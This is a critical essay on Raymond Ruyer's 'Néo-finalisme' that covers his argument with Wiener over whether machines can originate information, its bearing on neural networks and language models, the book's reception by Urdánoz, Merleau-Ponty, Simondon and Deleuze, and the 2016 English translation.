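Claparède-Petitpierre offers Ruyer a better defence, which is that Bateson's method describes behaviour and sets feeling aside, so adding more feedback loops cannot bring feeling back. For Ruyer, the kick is information to the dog because the dog has something at stake and feels it, which is close to Jonas's point about need. Claparède-Petitpierre admits that the scientific basis of Ruyer's theory still needs work, and concludes that the two accounts are compatible, with Bateson describing the mind from outside and Ruyer from inside. But a method that sets feeling aside cannot show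 that machines lack it, so Ruyer needs his claim about aggregates to show that they do.

### The conservation of information

Ruyer's other argument starts from Wiener's concession that no operation on a message can increase the information it carries from its source. Ruyer calls this the "principle of the conservation of information". It holds whether a machine stores, copies or amplifies a message or corrects errors in it. If people were machines of this kind, he argues, each person could only pass on what somebody else had supplied, so no message could ever begin.

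He illustrates this with the telephone. A receiver cannot start talking by itself, so a telephone needs people with something to say. Nobody can send a message by transmitting static and hoping that it will turn into words along the way, just as nobody can cross the ocean in a ship without fuel by hoping that water molecules will keep hitting the stern faster than the bow.

A theorem now called the data-processing inequality makes Wiener's concession exact. Let X be what a source sends, Y what a machine receives and Z what the machine puts out. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the machine computes Z from Y alone, then

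I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof is that, in this situation, I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term is the information Y still provides about X once we know Z, which is never negative.

Suppose a sender picks a message X from eight equally likely ones, numbered 0 to 7, and the machine receives it without error as Y. Since 8 = 2³, Y carries 3 bits about X. The machine then merges the messages in pairs, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, which leaves four possible values for its output Z. Z carries only 2 bits about X, because the merging removed the bit that identified which message in the pair the sender chose. No machine can recover that bit from Z alone.

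The theorem applies to any person or machine that works from Y alone, so it cannot distinguish between them. Ruyer points out elsewhere that a reader can restore a slightly scrambled text and see that "ROFD" must be Ford. But the reader can do this because he already knows the names of cars, and a spelling program with a list of names can do the same.

The source doesn't have to be a person either. An automatic weather station sends information about the temperature that nobody had before. Ruyer would say that its signals become a message only when somebody reads them, but that is a claim about meaning, which the theorem doesn't cover. Information as defined by Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded the theory, can even increase without any gain in meaning. A machine increases the information in its output by adding random digits, although they mean nothing and carry no information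 about X.

The theorem also doesn't concern novelty. A computer that calculates the next million digits of pi adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the program already determines them, but people still learn something that nobody knew.

### Where do messages begin?

These gaps between Ruyer's argument and the mathematics support Alix Veilhan's 2021 suggestion that Ruyer was pursuing his own project more than he was in dialogue with Wiener and Shannon. Gagnon finds this plausible but incomplete, and thinks the notes to the English translation suggest that Ruyer's arguments do bear on open questions about information. Gagnon's earlier article, *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique* (2013), shows how Ruyer's approach to information differed from Shannon's. For Shannon, a message carries more information the more improbable it is to the receiver. Ruyer thought about the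 sender, who has the message in mind and finds it simple and obvious.

Veilhan's criticism of Ruyer is stronger in Shannon's case than in Wiener's. Shannon said that meaning was irrelevant to his engineering problem, so Ruyer could not fault him for leaving it out. But Wiener applied the same measure to animals and societies, where meaning does matter. *Control Information Theory*, an article on the foundations of cybernetics, makes the related complaint that Wiener never worked out a definition of information suited to control.

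A mechanist can also explain how messages might begin among machines. A monkey that sees a leopard calls out, and its relatives climb a tree. The information comes from the leopard, and natural selection favours monkeys that call and respond in useful ways. Segall replies that selection can only work among creatures that already strive for something, as a bacterium does when it prefers one chemical to another. This reply assumes what the mechanist denies, since chemical reactions can steer a bacterium towards sugar whether or not it prefers anything.

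The claim that only human beings originate information also raises a difficulty within Ruyer's own philosophy. François Bonsack objected to the claim at a 1965 symposium at Royaumont, and Gagnon partly agrees. *Néo-finalisme* describes a universe of beings that form themselves, yet the 1954 passage on the early universe seems to imply that the world cannot sustain order unless a human being supplies it. Gagnon thinks Ruyer probably dropped some passages because he came to see them as misguided.

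Blanchard removes the conflict by taking Ruyer to mean that human beings pass on an inventiveness found in all life, since the brain had to form according to a theme before anyone could think with it. Ruyer says that the "I" is "not an absolute origin", though it is more than an organ of transmission. A speaker draws on themes and puts into the world something that "cannot simply be taken from another part of space".

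This makes Ruyer consistent, but it weakens the argument from information. If people also receive their themes from beyond themselves, a machine isn't disqualified just because it receives its material from elsewhere. Ruyer has to add that only an absolute form can take up a theme, which is already a premise of the argument from framing.

### Trained networks

Ruyer pictured engineers assembling a machine part by part, but they make a neural network differently. They choose its layout and give its connections random initial strengths, called weights. A training program then measures the error in the network's output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody chooses the final value of each weight, and engineers often cannot say what a particular weight does.

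So nobody assembled the finished network in the ordinary sense. Before training, it resembles the equipotential tissue of a young embryo. According to Gagnon's 2013 article, learning for Ruyer means setting up a new feedback circuit. A network that learns to steer a robot arguably does this.

Ruyer could reply in two ways. First, most language models keep the same weights after training, which fits his view that a machine functions only after somebody has finished forming it. This reply would not apply to a network that kept learning in use. Second, he could say that training proceeds step by step, so its product is still an aggregate. But then it no longer matters whether anyone assembled the network, and biologists also describe an embryo's growth as a step-by-step process.

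Segall applies the telephone argument to language models, which he calls relays that recombine what living people wrote. He accepts that they produce new patterns, but says that "novelty of pattern is not origination of meaning". He adds that models degrade when they train on their own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found this in 2024, but in models that trained on such output indiscriminately. Their result does not imply that a model can produce nothing of value beyond its training data.

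A mathematical result from 2026 bears on that question. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was about sets of polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a set passes a certain test on its derivatives, another set of polynomials can always reverse it. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

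Nobody had this counterexample before, so the model cannot have relayed it from the people who wrote its training data. That counts against Ruyer's principle if it means that a machine can never give people more than they put in. He could say that the counterexample was already implicit in the rules of algebra, but the same is true of every counterexample a human mathematician finds.

The result does not refute Segall's claim about meaning, because a system might find a counterexample without understanding it. It does not refute Ruyer's claim about framing either, because mathematicians had posed the problem and wanted the answer. Gagnon distinguishes helping people search through more than they could ever inspect from starting one's own search for knowledge. The counterexample is an impressive case of such help, but Ruyer's claim concerns who starts the search and why.

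## How was the book received, and what did the 2016 translation change?

*Néo-finalisme* attracted little discussion at first, and for decades philosophers knew it mainly through what others had borrowed from it. In 1953 the *Revue de métaphysique et de morale*, a leading French philosophy journal, published Louis Vax's introduction to Ruyer's metaphysics. La Deleuziana's *Bibliografia di e su Raymond Ruyer* also lists an article by Mikel Dufrenne from the same volume, about "a recent book on the knowledge of life". Dufrenne was probably reviewing *La connaissance de la vie* (1952), by the philosopher and historian of biology Georges Canguilhem, rather than a book by Ruyer, since the titles closely match.

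In 1947, Canguilhem discussed Ruyer's earlier *Éléments de psycho-biologie* in a note on the state of biological philosophy in France, so the note is not evidence of how readers received *Néo-finalisme*.

### A Dominican's reply

The most detailed early response came from Spain, where Teófilo Urdánoz, a Dominican friar who taught moral theology at Salamanca, wrote *La finalidad del mundo* for the journal *Estudios Filosóficos*. His obituary, Fundación Speiro's *Teófilo Urdánoz Aldaz, O. P. (1912-1987)*, dates the article to 1959.

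Urdánoz welcomed Ruyer as an unlikely ally, a philosopher who knew the sciences well and did not believe in the Christian God, yet found purpose throughout nature, as Thomas Aquinas had. Urdánoz also accepted the argument in Ruyer's last chapter from purposes *in* the world to a purpose *of* the world. Individual beings pursue their own ends and sometimes get in each other's way, but on the whole their activities fit together, so both men thought some wider order must lie behind them.

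In *La finalidad del mundo*, Urdánoz disagrees with Ruyer about God. He describes Ruyer's view as a "pantheist monism" in which God is both the one agent at work in every being and the ideal they all pursue, and he compares this God to Zeus, who kept changing shape. Urdánoz objects that a God who is pure intelligence must be entirely separate from matter. He adds that theories of this kind let the greater come from the lesser, as when life is supposed to emerge from lifeless atoms.

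The second objection is weak against Ruyer, who also rejected emergence and held that atoms had purposive activity from the start. The first is a real disagreement that follows from Ruyer's account of consciousness. If a visual field needs no viewer outside it, Ruyer has less reason to think that the universe needs one.

### What Merleau-Ponty and Simondon took

Ruyer presented his idea of the trans-spatial to the Société française de philosophie in January 1948, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher of perception, took it up in his lectures on nature at the Collège de France in the late 1950s. Merleau-Ponty agreed that no single part or moment of a growing animal contains its organisation. But he looked for that organisation in the relations between the parts and stages of the body, and resisted giving it a realm of its own beyond space. His version assumes less than Ruyer's,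 but it also explains less, because it has no separate theme that could guide the embryo.

Ruyer thought that a message must begin with someone who grasps its sense. Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology, argued instead in his 1958 thesis that information arises in a system whose parts do not yet fit together. In one of his examples, the two eyes receive slightly different images, and we see depth when the visual system resolves the mismatch. Neither image shows depth by itself, and no theme has to supply it from outside. This is compatible with the mathematics of information, because the two images together carry information that neither carries alone.

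The two men also disagreed about technical progress. Both wrote articles called "Les limites du progrès humain", which the Revue de métaphysique et de morale lists in its *Table des auteurs* (1958) for Ruyer and its *Table des articles* (1959) for Simondon. Ruyer argued that technical progress speeds up for a time and then levels off, and that once the technical framework is stable, people can turn their energy to other things.

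Simondon replied that the limit of technology need not be the limit of human progress. He thought humanity develops in cycles, and that language, religion and technology have each dominated one. Each cycle eventually stops producing anything new, and there is progress if the next one involves more of what a human being is. Simondon therefore saw technology as part of how people develop, whereas Ruyer treated it as equipment that they might one day more or less finish.

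### What Deleuze took

Gilles Deleuze made the most use of Ruyer. In *The Fold* (1988), his book on Leibniz, he adopted Ruyer's division between absolute forms and aggregates. He wrote that the great difference in nature separates individuals from crowds and cuts across the organic and the inorganic alike. Smith quotes Deleuze's description of Ruyer as "the most recent of Leibniz's great disciples". Deleuze had in mind Leibniz's monads, the indivisible, mind-like units that make up Leibniz's universe. Ruyer, however, had refused to count Leibniz as a real finalist.

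In *What Is Philosophy?* (1991), Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari applied absolute survey to the brain, as Ruyer had, and also to philosophical concepts. They argued that a concept has several components that hold together at once, with no outside position from which to inspect them. Descartes's cogito, for instance, combines doubting, thinking and being, and removing any of these produces a different concept.

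This is a large change, because concepts do not form and maintain themselves the way Ruyer's absolute forms do. Deleuze and Guattari kept his account of how a thing can be one and many at once, but their use of it does not require his finalism.

### Out of print and back

Ruyer became famous for a while through a hoax. In 1974 he published *La Gnose de Princeton*, in which he claimed to reveal the ideas of a secretive group of American scientists. He had invented the group to bring his own philosophy to a wider public. The book was an immediate bestseller, and the French press called him "the Sage of Nancy". But by the end of the century, according to Smith, all his books were out of print.

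Smith blames Ruyer's independence from the movements that dominated French philosophy in his lifetime, such as existentialism, Marxism and structuralism. Vaillant adds that Ruyer was trying to restore the reputation of panpsychism and of vitalism, the view that life depends on something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry. His timing probably hurt him as well, since much of the biology in *Néo-finalisme* must have looked dated after 1965, when Jacob and Monod shared a Nobel Prize for their work on how cells control their genes.

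La Deleuziana's list of essential writings on Ruyer shows how long the neglect lasted. After the two articles of 1953, it includes only one book, from 1974, before a collection that Vax co-edited in 1995, more than forty years after his introduction. Five of its nine entries date from 2005 to 2013. The list is selective. It omits Urdánoz, as well as *L'activité signifiante de la nature* (Cunningham, 1996), a review of *Néo-finalisme* published in a Quebec theology and philosophy journal 44 years after the book first appeared.

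Presses Universitaires de France reissued the book in 2012 with a preface by Fabrice Colonna, who had published a study of Ruyer five years earlier. The reissue appeared in MétaphysiqueS, a series edited by a younger group of philosophers that included Quentin Meillassoux. In 2014 the book was on the syllabus of the agrégation, the competitive examination that selects teachers for French schools, in which Ruyer had come first in 1924. Smith thinks its inclusion made the book close to canonical, and he names Deleuze's many references to Ruyer as a main reason for the revival.

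### The English edition

The University of Minnesota Press published Alyosha Edlebi's translation of Ruyer's book in 2016, as number 36 in its Posthumanities series. Edlebi had also translated Meillassoux and François Laruelle, another contemporary French philosopher. Mark B. N. Hansen, a professor of literature at Duke University, wrote the introduction. Edlebi's afterword is titled "The Ends of Thought" in the bookseller Fishpond's contents list, but "The Idea of the End" in a library record.

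Three of Ruyer's words gave a translator particular trouble. The hardest was *survol*, which comes from the verb for flying over something. French speakers use it of aircraft, and also of skimming a text. Edlebi translates it as "survey", as Hugh Tomlinson and Graham Burchell had done in their 1994 version of *What Is Philosophy?*

Gagnon uses "flying over", which is more literal than "survey", in reviewing the cybernetics translation in *Notes critiques* (2024). This keeps Ruyer's image but loses his point that absolute survey has no vantage point. A reader who pictures a pilot will put back the separate observer Ruyer was trying to remove.

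Urdánoz, for example, used the Spanish verb *sobrevolar*, "to fly over", and concluded that the final purpose of the universe must fly over it too, and so lie outside the world. Merleau-Ponty made matters harder for French readers by using *pensée de survol* for thinking as if one could view the world from nowhere in particular. "Survey" avoids the image of an aeroplane, but it still suggests a surveyor, and English readers may think of maps or questionnaires.

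Ruyer's axiological cogito relies on *sens* as both "meaning" and "direction". If the word meant only "meaning", the argument would seem to be about language, and a mechanist could agree that sentences have meanings without conceding anything about purpose. "Direction" alone would be too broad, since even a falling stone has one. Edlebi translates the word as "sense", which keeps the ambiguity, although few English speakers use it for a direction. The translation therefore preserves a step that French readers could easily miss, because *sens* is an ordinary French word with both meanings.

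The French word *liaison* can mean a chemical bond, a link between ideas or the sounding of a usually silent consonant between two words. Edlebi translated it as "bond". Ruyer wrote that metaphysics should turn scientific observations into "a knowledge of bonds" (p. 224), because things that look alike can hold together in different ways. "Bond" suits a water molecule well but sounds odd for the colours in a visual field. The oddness is useful because it lets readers notice that Ruyer uses one word for both chemical and conscious unity.

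### What reviewers made of it

Smith called the translation "superb" and ranked the pages on absolute survey among the most original in twentieth-century philosophy. Smith disagreed mainly with readers who call Ruyer a panpsychist. The literary theorist Claire Colebrook also praised Edlebi's skill, though in a back-cover endorsement, not an independent review.

He also drew attention to the book's ranking of the sciences, which gets less notice. Ruyer compares the universe to a bundle of fibres, each the continuous history of an individual. He classes quantum physics, embryology and psychology as primary sciences because they study individuals, and thermodynamics and population biology as secondary because they study what large numbers of individuals do on average. By this standard an elephant is more "microscopic" than a soap bubble (p. 106), because the elephant is a true individual, whatever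 its size. Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century founder of positivism, had instead placed the physical sciences near the base of his hierarchy and the study of society at the top.

Smith regards this as a major innovation in the philosophy of science. The distinction between individuals and averages is useful, but the ranking demotes the science most awkward for Ruyer. Natural selection works on populations, but depending on averages does not make it a less basic explanation of why animals have stomachs. The ranking also assumes that Ruyer has correctly identified the true individuals, which his critics dispute.

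### The order of the translations

Ruyer published his book on metaphysics in 1952, the one on cybernetics in 1954 and the one on embryology in 1958. In English, *Neofinalism* appeared in 2016 and the embryology book, *The Genesis of Living Forms*, in 2020. Progressive Geographies' *Raymond Ruyer, Cybernetics and the Origin of Information* (2023) announced the cybernetics book for December 2023, and it is usually dated 2024. Italian readers had a different introduction to Ruyer, since *The Genesis of Living Forms* appeared in Italian in 1966 and neither of the two earlier books is among the Italian translations La Deleuziana lists.

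English readers therefore first met Ruyer as a metaphysician and a source for Deleuze. Colebrook recommended reading him alongside "contemporary vitalisms and new materialisms", two movements that treat matter as active. When Smith brings up artificial intelligence in his review, he writes that engineers are still trying to build an artificial brain, yet every human embryo already knows how to build a real one. He does not mention the 1954 book or discuss its main question, whether a machine can originate information.

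The order was not the only cause, since Deleuze's readers were a large part of the audience for a translation and would probably have looked for absolute forms whichever book came first. But the delay did affect the discussion of machines. Ruyer's case against Wiener reached most English readers after chatbots had become popular, so Woodward and Segall could present it almost immediately as a comment on self-driving cars and language models. Other recent work stays closer to biology. In 2025 Sauvagnargues wrote about Ruyer and the egg, and Dahiya wrote about viruses.

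### Ruyer's politics

The translations leave out Ruyer's social and political writing, which began with a 1930 thesis on the future of humanity according to Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and philosopher. After the protests of May 1968 he published *Éloge de la société de consommation* (1969), a defence of consumer society, and *Les nuisances idéologiques* (1972), an attack on ideologies. His 1977 book on Homer was published by Copernic, which was close to the Nouvelle Droite, a French far-right intellectual movement, though this does not prove that he shared the publisher's views.

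The most serious political criticism is that Ruyer's thought ends in praise of colonial domination. His basic division between absolute forms and aggregates gives little support to this charge, since it makes every human being an absolute form and every crowd an aggregate. However, Smith includes culture among the absolute forms. If a culture is an individual with a theme of its own, someone could claim that a higher culture may direct a lower one, much as an organism directs its cells.

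That claim would require a way to rank cultures. Ruyer's belief in absolute values, which Vaillant emphasises, could provide one, because it lets him say that some cultures realise those values better than others. But even a correct ranking would not give one people the right to rule another.
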